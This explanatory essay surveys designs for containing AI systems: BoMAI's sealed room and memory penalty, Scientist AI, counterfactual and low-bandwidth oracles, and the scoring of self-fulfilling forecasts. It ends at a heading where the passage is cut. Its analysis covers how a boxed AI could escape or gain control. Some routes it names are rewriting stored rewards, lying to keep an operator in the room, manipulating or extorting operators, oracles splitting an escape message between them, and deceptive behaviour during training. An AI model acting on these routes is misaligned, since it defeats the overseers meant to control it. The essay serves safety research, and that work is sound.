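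Bengio and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They group possible predictors by how well each one meets the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, the probability is at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training can make dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training directly rewards those errors. The inequality would also hold if C and R were large, so these arguments have to be right for the result to show that the probability is small.

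The proof doesn't cover misuse of the predictor, agents built on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that part of it might pursue an aim of its own. They expect that such a part would either show up in the predictor's explanations or need the coordinated errors they consider rare.

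Nobody knows how to certify that a large network has no concept of itself, but engineers can check whether its training process uses feedback from published answers. They would have to look beyond the code, because people can supply that feedback too. One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that prediction projects whose answers happen to help them avoid being shut down will outlast the others, even if none of their systems has a concept of itself.

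## Can a boxed system be made indifferent to the world outside the box?

Designers could let a boxed agent learn anything about itself and its surroundings if it had nothing to gain from affecting them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. "Myopic" means that the agent counts only the rewards it will receive soon. "Unambitious" means that it has no use for power over the outside world. Ordinary reward-maximizers such as AIXI do, because they could use that power to seize control of their own rewards.

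### A sealed room with a person inside

BoMAI's operator sits inside the sealed room with the screen, unlike the clerk in the earlier example, who sat outside the locked room. BoMAI and the operator interact in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI shows a text of limited length, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection and runs an operating system that engineers have proved correct.

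The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode by filling every remaining step with an empty text and a reward of 0. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each of the first four and then leaves. The episode's total reward is 3.2, whatever happens afterwards. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it, which locks the door again.

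BoMAI picks its actions to maximize total reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. It considers many world-models, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans with the most probable one.

In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead, so that BoMAI can learn without running its own experiments. In his forum post about the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen explained that an agent exploring out of pure curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether that produced a high reward. The probability of a mentor episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so this probability falls towards zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as the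 mentor would.

### Why outside influence earns nothing

The safety argument uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An action in episode 5 affects the room, including the operator, and the room determines the rewards of episode 5. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, when an operator enters or leaves. An action in episode 5 can therefore change the outside world after the episode ends, and through it the rewards of episode 6. But no path leads from the action to the outside world and back to a reward in episode 5. Since BoMAI counts only that episode's rewards when choosing the action, it is indifferent to the action's effects on the outside world.

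This argument depends on the channels out of the box staying closed while the door is shut, and on nothing interfering with BoMAI's computation. It doesn't depend on BoMAI being ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and his co-authors expect an advanced version to infer that an outside world exists, and they argue that even an omniscient BoMAI would keep to its task.

The rule about the door can lead BoMAI to give false answers. In the comments under Cohen's post, the researcher Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI would still say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and BoMAI would lose the rest of its rewards. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can grade without leaving.

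### A reward stored in silicon

The designers found a more serious problem themselves. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the first paper, notes that the rewards of a finished episode seem set in stone but are really stored "in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". If the operator enters a reward of 0.8, that number is in a memory cell, and somebody could change it later. BoMAI might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that changes the 0.8 to a 1.

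Whether BoMAI would have a reason to do this depends on what its world-model treats as the reward. In a given-reward model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in a stored-reward model it is the number the computer holds. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the two models predict the same numbers for every action BoMAI has taken and differ only on actions it hasn't taken. Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor after every observation, so ordinary experience never changes the ratio between them.

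The stored-reward model removes the protection that the episodes were meant to provide. If a reward for episode 5 can depend on what happens to a chip next week, then power over the outside world next week is useful in episode 5. The causal diagram hasn't changed, but BoMAI plans with its world-model, which may not match the diagram.

Agents other than BoMAI face the same difficulty. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never be sure from its observations whether a reward is a sign that something pleased people or is itself the thing that pleased them. They list myopia as a possible remedy but have concerns about it. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, if an agent adds up rewards without a time limit, the mere possibility of someday overwriting its reward gives it a reason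 to avoid being switched off now and to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking control.

### Making memory expensive

Since the data can't separate the two models, the fix is to change the probabilities BoMAI starts with. Each of its world-models is a Turing machine that reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes predicted observations and rewards on a third. It also has two work tapes for its calculations, one limited to ℓ cells and the other unlimited.

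The machine can write predictions only during episodes, when it can calculate only on the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape.

A given-reward model fits this arrangement well. While the door is shut, nothing outside affects what the operator enters, so the model can treat the outside world as frozen. After the episode, it can use the unlimited tape to work out what has happened outside and what the next operator will know. A stored-reward model must record the reward before the episode phase ends, even though the reward may depend on what people do after the door opens. It must calculate those later events in advance, on the short tape.

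In the 2019 version, a model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of cells on the short tape, so each extra cell multiplies the probability by β. The 2021 version also penalizes the machine's internal states, because they can hold information too. A machine with S states gets a weight proportional to β^(ℓ + log₂S) / (S²N), where N is the number of machines with S states. Apart from the effect of the denominator, doubling the number of states multiplies the weight by β, just as adding one cell does.

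Suppose a given-reward model needs 1,000 cells, a stored-reward model needs 1,020, and both have predicted every episode equally well. If they are otherwise alike, the stored-reward model is β^20 times as probable as the given-reward model. That ratio is about 12 percent when β is 0.9 and less than a millionth when β is 0.5. BoMAI plans with the given-reward model in both cases.

Now suppose that the stored-reward model starts with a thousandfold advantage because it is a simpler program. When β is 0.9, it is favored over the given-reward model by about 122 to 1, however many episodes pass. When β is 0.5, the given-reward model is favored by about 1,049 to 1. The designers must therefore make β small enough without knowing how much the real candidates differ in memory use or simplicity.

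A very small β makes BoMAI slow to learn. When β is 0.5, a crude model with 100 cells starts 2^900 times as probable as an accurate one with 1,000 cells. If the accurate model assigns twice as much probability to the events of each episode, the two become equally probable after 900 episodes. When β is 1/1,024, this takes 9,000 episodes.

### The theorem and its main assumption

The theorem is about "benign" models. A model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that never depends on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the number in the memory cell isn't, because what the operator does after leaving could change it. A model whose rewards match nothing recognizable is also non-benign.

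The Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model. A model is "sufficiently accurate" if, given BoMAI's actual behavior, the probability it assigns to any future event is within some small ε of the true probability. The intuition is that any accurate model has to represent the room, and a non-benign one also has to represent part of the outside world.

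Under this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof relies on two facts about BoMAI's most probable model. With probability 1, it eventually becomes and stays accurate, and if β is small enough, it very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model. By the assumption, an accurate non-benign model would use more memory, so the most probable model must be benign.

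The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a result about behavior in the limit needed such machinery. He was discussing an earlier version of the design, which penalized computing time instead of memory and gave departing operators amnesia. He argued that if BoMAI acted on a mistaken belief that it could gain by corrupting its memory, the belief would lead to a wrong prediction, and BoMAI would then consider it less probable. This could happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI would eventually stop anyway. Cohen replied that he wanted safety to come from something that didn't require dangerous behavior along the way. Christiano's argument shows that a guarantee about the limit can be weak by itself, since an agent could satisfy it after causing several disasters.

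### Does modeling more of the world take more memory?

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated control tasks. They measured a task's size by the number of variables describing its state, and a neural network's memory by its width, the number of units in its largest hidden layer (a layer between the input and output). For each of ten tasks, they took the narrowest network that scored above the median.

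The network widths ranged from 8, for swinging up a pendulum with 3 state variables, to 1,600, for a difficult two-legged walking task with 24. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks, but the relationship was loose. An easier walking task also had 24 variables, yet its network was only 400 units wide. The network for a task with 2 variables was 20 units wide, wider than the pendulum's.

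This evidence only weakly supports the assumption. Leaderboard entrants chose their own widths, and a network that learns to act may not contain a world-model. The assumption also concerns one environment inside a larger one, such as a room inside a city, and none of the comparisons tested that. Cohen and colleagues name this as the next thing to test and don't claim to have settled the matter.

Several commenters on Cohen's post had described models that might get around a penalty of this sort. They were discussing the time penalty, but their examples raise similar questions about memory:

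- To predict the operator's rewards, a model must predict what the operator is thinking, and the operator may be thinking about the world outside. Simulating that world could help, so a non-benign model might need little extra. Cohen granted that the simulation would be partly useful but expected a cheaper calculation to do the same job.
- A model with aims of its own could predict zero reward for every action it didn't want BoMAI to take. BoMAI would avoid those actions and never discover the error. Such a model might even save resources, because it wouldn't have to work out what the forbidden actions would really earn.
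- A model could simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve, predict the operator accurately for a long time, and then falsify a prediction to steer BoMAI. Cohen awarded Wei Dai $120 for a version of this objection, the largest prize in the discussion. The later memory limit applies only during episodes, so these beings could still do much of their planning between them.

### Building the room

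Cohen and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a design for the room, which they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box, with a Faraday cage on the outside to block radio waves. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and blocking one of them ends the episode and opens the doors. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside, though they consider the job much safer than coal mining.

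The proposal assumes that information can travel only by vibrations, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. Vibrations are the hardest to stop, because at least one solid support has to cross the box's vacuums. One part of the support would damp vibrations, and another would add enough random noise to bury whatever remained. A person can produce only a limited amount of energy during an episode, so the designers could keep the information that gets out below a chosen number of bits. The proposal does not specify how to engineer the damping. It also considers neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. An operator could in principle signal by moving around and blocking them, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

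This analysis mostly covers what the operator could transmit, whereas in Lampson's covert channels and the earlier street lamp example, the signal comes from the computer. When a commenter asked about the power supply, the cooling and the air, Cohen proposed putting the power supply in the concrete too and capping the rate at which the computer draws power. The outer vacuum and the cage would have to stop the computer's sound and radio waves. The commenter still didn't trust the room, because engineers can show that something is impossible only under a particular theory of physics, and a superintelligent AI might know a better one. Cohen thought that further routes were very unlikely and that people should shut BoMAI down if they discovered one.

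A leak would help BoMAI less than it would help an ordinary boxed AI with long-term aims. If BoMAI uses a benign model, sending a message out is worthless to it unless the message changes a reward before the episode ends. Someone outside would have to receive the message and affect the room while the door was still shut. A short time limit on episodes would make this harder.

### The computer inside the environment

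The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, as results in computer science normally do. But this proof is about an agent that might benefit from tampering, and whether the computation stays untouched is the very point at issue. Suppose a hardware fault changes a stored reward from 0.3 to 0.9 before BoMAI learns from it. A model that predicts the stored reward and allows for faults would predict the 0.9 better than a model that predicts the reward originally given, so the evidence would eventually favor the wrong model.

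The paper calls an environment "true" if BoMAI's actual observations and rewards come from it. If outside events can alter those rewards, a perfectly accurate model may be non-benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then be false, because it would require that model to use more memory than itself. The theorem therefore can't show that BoMAI is safe on a computer where people can reach the stored rewards. At most, it shows that BoMAI won't come to believe people have such access when they don't.

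The proof also assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models. According to the 2019 paper, this holds if a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate the world. But the world includes the computer that runs BoMAI, and Demski and Garrabrant emphasize that an embedded agent is smaller than its world. BoMAI would have to simulate that whole world alongside many alternatives.

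The design avoids part of this problem because each world-model takes BoMAI's actions as input and doesn't have to reproduce the calculation that chose them. A world-model would need to represent that calculation if its results also reached the operator by another route. For example, the operator might have read answers from a second copy of BoMAI, run by people outside, before coming in.

No real computer could run BoMAI as defined, and its designers call it "wildly intractable". They hope it will guide practical systems, much as minimax, a simple method of searching through game moves, came before the program AlphaZero. A practical system would only approximate BoMAI, so it would need its own proof that it was unambitious.

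The theorem also doesn't give the episode after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the danger before then is small. Long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, the mentor's episodes can teach it that rewards stop when the door opens. This is reassuring about plans to collect more reward from the operator later, but it does less to rule out the stored-reward model, which also predicts zeros after the door opens unless someone changes them.

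### The person in the room

Even a BoMAI that never cared about the outside world could harm it through the operator. It earns reward for convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell whether its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this fault by trial and error. If a proposal turned out wrong, a better-informed team could go in and ask for the strongest argument against the next one. Wei Dai objected that every counterargument would need checking too, so the team could face an exponentially growing tree of arguments.

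BoMAI might also find it easier to manipulate the operator than to do the work. One commenter concluded that the design would never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator's mind. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the box to extort high rewards, but Cohen and colleagues think such threats would have little effect, because the operator could defeat them by doing nothing after leaving.

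Wei Dai was more worried that an operator might leave the box with a harmful but very persuasive worldview and spread it. Cohen thought this kind of catastrophe unlikely, since BoMAI would gain nothing from the spread and so wouldn't aim for it. That is a reason to expect fewer disasters than from an agent that aimed to cause them. But an idea that makes one person devoted to an AI may well appeal to others, so BoMAI could produce a contagious idea while trying to influence only the operator.

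The 2021 paper suggests a variant that rewards useful information instead of persuasion. After talking to BoMAI, the operator states a probability p that some event will happen. BoMAI's score is log p if it happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, if the operator says 90 percent, BoMAI scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. BoMAI predicts the record of what happened as if its actions couldn't affect it, so it has no incentive to rig the outcome. Like SilentCal's oracle, this variant depends on a built-in belief that may be false, since the operator could leave the room and influence the event.

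### Short horizons in trained agents

Researchers have since tried short horizons without the sealed room. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards an agent only for each step's near-term results and an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks good for the longer run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the method can prevent language-model agents from cheating through multi-step plans, for example in a programming task that involves writing tests. It adds that short horizons reduce performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

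*MONA* doesn't guarantee that a short-sighted agent won't cheat. Its appendix gives a decision problem in which an agent with a longer horizon earns less in total than one with a shorter horizon, which makes it hard to prove that shortening the horizon always rules out a particular kind of cheating. The paper argues that a short-sighted agent could still stumble on a long-term trick, but that this is much less likely, and less dangerous, than planning one.

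BoMAI's horizon is part of the formula it uses to choose actions, whereas a neural network learns how to choose through training. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, warns that training might produce a deceptive network, which would behave well for now so it could pursue another aim later. Scoring each step only on its near-term results wouldn't necessarily expose such a network, because it could behave well during training and score the same as an honest one.

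## What happens when an oracle's answers change the facts they describe?

Suppose a box works perfectly. It has no side channels, nobody can reach the hardware, and nothing leaves the room except printed answers. People still read the answers and act on them, and sometimes their actions change what they asked about.

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody made it. If a trusted forecaster announces that a city's filling stations will run out of fuel next week, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the stations run out. A prediction can also defeat itself. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when so many people take that route that it jams. A prediction is performative if making it makes the predicted outcome more or less likely.

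The closed-channels claim still holds in these cases, but an oracle might choose its answers for the sake of their effects.

### When the accurate answer scores worst

Suppose an oracle reports a probability p that the stations will run out of fuel, and readers' reactions make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 0 calms drivers and leaves a 10 percent chance of a shortage, while a forecast of 1 sends them to the pumps and raises the chance to 90 percent. A forecast is accurate only if it equals the probability it brings about. Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives p = 0.5, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

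Operators who want accurate forecasts might penalize the oracle by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it doesn't. Weighting each penalty by its probability gives the expected penalty:

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Forecast | True probability after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 |
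| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The accurate forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected penalty because squared error penalizes unpredictable outcomes as well as misstated probabilities. A forecast of 1 is 10 percentage points too high, but its expected penalty is lower because the outcome is then 90% likely rather than 50%. An oracle that takes its own influence into account therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0 or 1. These two answers tie, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer a city with fuel to one without.

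Squared error is normally a sensible way to score forecasts because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, a condition that an oracle with many readers doesn't meet. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper stating that neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast can influence the event.

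Demski wrote a story about this problem in 2019, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company is developing a machine that will predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern warns the founder that the machine can't be a passive observer, because stocks will rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. When several predictions would each come true, the machine needs some way to choose between them. The intern wants to teach it human values so that it picks the best future. The founder is appalled by a product that would steer the world on purpose, and decides that it will give the answer with the smallest expected error. That rule still chooses between futures, because it favors whichever is easiest to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that, since life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control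 of a hostile AI.

### Can a different scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, some pattern of reactions makes an inaccurate report score better than the only accurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both accurate and best-scoring. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

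Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error can be inaccurate. If the true probability of a shortage is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the accurate forecast is 0.3. But expected squared error is lowest at a forecast of about 0.23, which makes the true probability about 0.29. In a linear relationship like this one, expected squared error is always lowest at a forecast of 0 or 1 once a change in the forecast changes the true probability by more than half as much.

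A question may also have several accurate answers. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate. But under their formula for how readers react, a forecast of 100 percent has the lowest squared error, and it makes a run about 95 percent likely. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and nearly the worst for the bank.

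For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to accuracy, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But these rules make accuracy matter much more in some ranges than in others. With reactions as strong as in the fuel example and a permitted error of 0.01, one such rule makes accuracy near two-thirds about 12,000 times as important as accuracy near one-half. A network trained this way might learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

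Another approach is to change what the oracle optimizes, so that it is rewarded for matching the truth but not for moving it. Operators can hold the world's reaction fixed while they adjust the forecast, and then let the world react again. In the fuel example, a forecast of 0.3 produces a true probability of 0.34, so the next forecast is 0.34, which produces 0.372, and so on towards 0.5. The process ends at an accurate answer, but if there are several, the starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55 percent leads down to 10 percent, and a first forecast of 65 percent leads up to 90.

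Even an accurate answer may not be very informative. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that predictions can influence events and still be calibrated, meaning that things forecast at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that such predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The forecast of 0.5 is a little like this, because it is exactly right but a driver learns no more from it than from a coin flip.

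### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even with an arbitrarily capable oracle. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that being released would give it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer removes its incentive to give an answer that gets it released, but also removes any incentive to give a useful answer.

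Their counterfactual oracle gets around this with a random event E, called an erasure. In most episodes there is no erasure. The oracle prints its answer, receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. In a small fraction of episodes, the answer goes to an automatic judge and nobody reads it. The judge waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

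R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn something only if nobody reads its answer, so it does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure, written E(F | E). The answer can't influence this value, because in an erasure it has no readers.

Suppose the chance of a fuel shortage is 0.3 when nobody sees a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.3. If the forecast isn't erased, people read it, and their reactions move the true probability to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The published answer is then 4 percentage points too low, even though the oracle did what its designers intended.

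The same gap appeared when Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction, publishing the correct counterfactual prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

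The design suits questions where publishing the answer makes little difference to the outcome, or where people want to know what would happen without a forecast. An automatic judge must also be able to settle the questions. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test it during an erasure, even though nobody has read the oracle's advice about it. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If operators erase one answer in a hundred, it gets feedback on about 100 of every 10,000 answers.

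### What the erasure has to guarantee

The counterfactual oracle depends heavily on the boundary around the machine. An erased answer still exists as a pattern in the judge's memory, and the design requires that nobody read it there or infer it from a side channel. If an engineer does read it, the answer can affect events in an episode that counts toward the oracle's score.

The judging program still reads the answer, even when no one else does. Armstrong and O'Rorke's guarantee depends on nobody being able to manipulate that program. An answer that exploited a bug in it could get a high score without predicting anything. Restricting answers to a single number makes this harder, but the judge's inputs and the stored reward still need protection.

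The oracle must not be able to influence the random number generator that determines whether an erasure happens. In the fuel example, where F is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise, two scoring rules can favor the same report, o = 0.3, but give the oracle opposite incentives to interfere. Under −(F − o)², its expected score is −0.21 in an erasure and 0 without one, so it would gain by preventing erasures. Under 2Fo − o², its expected score in an erasure is 0.09, so it would gain by causing them. And if the oracle could tell before answering that people were going to read its answer, it would have no reason to be accurate, because every answer would score 0.

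The reward of 0 also has to be final. BoMAI's designers worried that somebody might later overwrite a finished episode's reward in memory. Similarly, an oracle that cared about the stored number could try to persuade its readers to change it after the shutdown.

### Other oracles and repeated questions

If an oracle's answer to an important question were erased, people would probably ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. If the first oracle expects a second oracle to answer the same question in public, its forecast of what happens after an erasure will include the public's reaction to the second answer. Erasing the first answer then no longer prevents a forecast from influencing the outcome.

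*Underspecification of Oracle AI* extends the problem to separate organizations. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. In the fuel shortage example, if one oracle publishes 0.3, the other should predict 0.34, and the first should then predict 0.372. The two answers agree only at 0.5, the fixed point that the erasures were meant to make irrelevant. In the bank example, two such oracles could settle on either 10 percent or 90 percent.

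A different hypothetical might avoid this. The oracle could predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would want to build one. It could predict a world in which nobody can build any oracle, but that world may be too unlike ours to be useful, and operators can't create training episodes from it. The essay also suggests imagining that the oracle is replaced by a much simpler one that always gives the same probabilities. If the simple oracle always forecast a 20 percent chance of a fuel shortage, the real oracle would report 26 percent, and the regress would stop there.

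Asking an oracle counterfactual questions also doesn't guarantee that it has no motive to influence the real world. A network might predict the imaginary world while understanding the real one, and shade its predictions to influence which questions people ask next. It would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions if its goal were to maximize its total accuracy, or from no more questions at all if its goal were to minimize its total inaccuracy. A myopic oracle, which considers each prediction by itself, would have neither incentive. The essay describes myopia as a plausible result of ordinary training, but one that nobody can yet guarantee.

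It also gives a reason for optimism. A network trained on past events with a proper scoring rule does equally well whether it maximizes its expected score or just reports the probabilities it has estimated. Reporting them takes less calculation, so training may favor it. An oracle that just reports its estimates would have no preference between two accurate forecasts, although something would still have to determine which one it gives.

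### Limiting the size of the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle. The operators draw up a list L of permitted answers, none of which they think could lead to the oracle's release, and people always read the answer it picks. A list of 32 answers allows 5 bits per question. If the operators ask which of several companies' stocks will do best next week, they could use the reward

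R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's eventual rank. The best company earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0.

The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless. Separate oracles could do this together. Suppose operators consider answers of up to 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't grade the first half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply half of a message that gets them released.

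Even a one-bit answer can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the oracle may say only whether there will be a fuel shortage, and drivers treat "yes" as a 100 percent chance of one and "no" as a 0 percent chance. Without an answer from the oracle, the city would avoid a shortage 70 percent of the time. Once drivers hear an answer, it is right 90 percent of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no", so the oracle's choice largely determines whether the city runs out of fuel. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

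It isn't obvious how to grade the answers to some questions. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, the project's success alone doesn't show that the choice was good. One proposal is to also fund a project picked at random and reward the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. But the money may help a project succeed, so the comparison works only if both projects get similar treatment.

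### How far text alone moves people

Limits on length are mainly a defense against persuasion, the only escape route in Yudkowsky's AI-box game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion than those few games. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

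The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This partly supports the idea that restricting output weakens persuasion, though the restricted AI still moved people nearly 10 points. A 51-word reply carries about 2,400 bits as plain text, so the result is weak evidence about an oracle limited to 5 bits.

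AI also influenced behavior. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

These results are averages, though, and a boxed AI might need to persuade only one operator. The experiments measured political opinions and donations, and none asked anyone to break a security rule. A forecast can also fulfill itself without persuasive language. Drivers fill their tanks because they trust the number, and they would trust a more accurate oracle more.

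### Scientist AI and the effects of its own forecasts

Scientist AI, the question-answering system that Bengio and others proposed in 2025, mainly outputs probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that even a purely predictive system might have several self-fulfilling answers to choose from. It proposes ensuring that each question has only one correct probability. One way is to state in the question that the AI's output has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. If the question about the fuel shortage includes that assumption, the system should report 0.3, as the counterfactual oracle does, but nobody has to actually erase the answer.

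This approach relies on the system's ability to reason about hypothetical worlds instead of on the erasure mechanism. If a question's premise contradicts what the system knows, the premise has probability zero and the correct answer is undefined. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so a hidden aim could determine which answer the system gives. The proposal is to reject such questions and to have a second copy of the system estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

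In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the predictor consider its influence openly. They treat publishing a forecast as an intervention in the world, and train the predictor to answer questions such as "How likely is a shortage if the published forecast is 0.3?" The answer to that one is 0.34. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(shortage | do(published forecast = q))

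where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks an intervention. In the fuel example, only 0.5 satisfies this. If no value does, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

If several values do, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. For the bank, it could publish 10 percent instead of 90. This is close to what the intern wanted in Demski's story, except that the preference for less harm comes from those rules and not from the predictor. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that question open.

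The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an increase in risk from 1 to 2 percent raises them by about 0.7. This rule only makes sense if withholding the forecast is the safe option, which may not be true for a flood warning. According to the paper, a real deployment would also have to check separately whether many forecasts that each pass the test add up to a serious risk.

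The predictor must not learn to prefer some effects of its forecasts to others. Bengio and colleagues illustrate why with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could use its forecasts to push the number towards a target, and no check of their accuracy would reveal this.

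Bengio and colleagues propose a symmetry requirement on training. Training must treat two possible futures alike when the evidence gives no reason to distinguish them. If the predictor itself has this symmetry, it must push the number down at −3 as much as it pushes it up at 3, so it can't steer the number to 5 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Many real outcomes have no mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the requirement is hard to test by watching what a system does.

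## Do present-day AI systems model the machines and tests that contain them?

An oracle answers a question and stops. Many of the AI systems people now use are agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out some of what they write. They work through long tasks by running programs, searching the web and reading the results. An agent encounters far more of its surroundings than a computer that receives only typed questions, so it has more chances to form the self-model that the third part of the assumption rules out.

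### A model and the software around it

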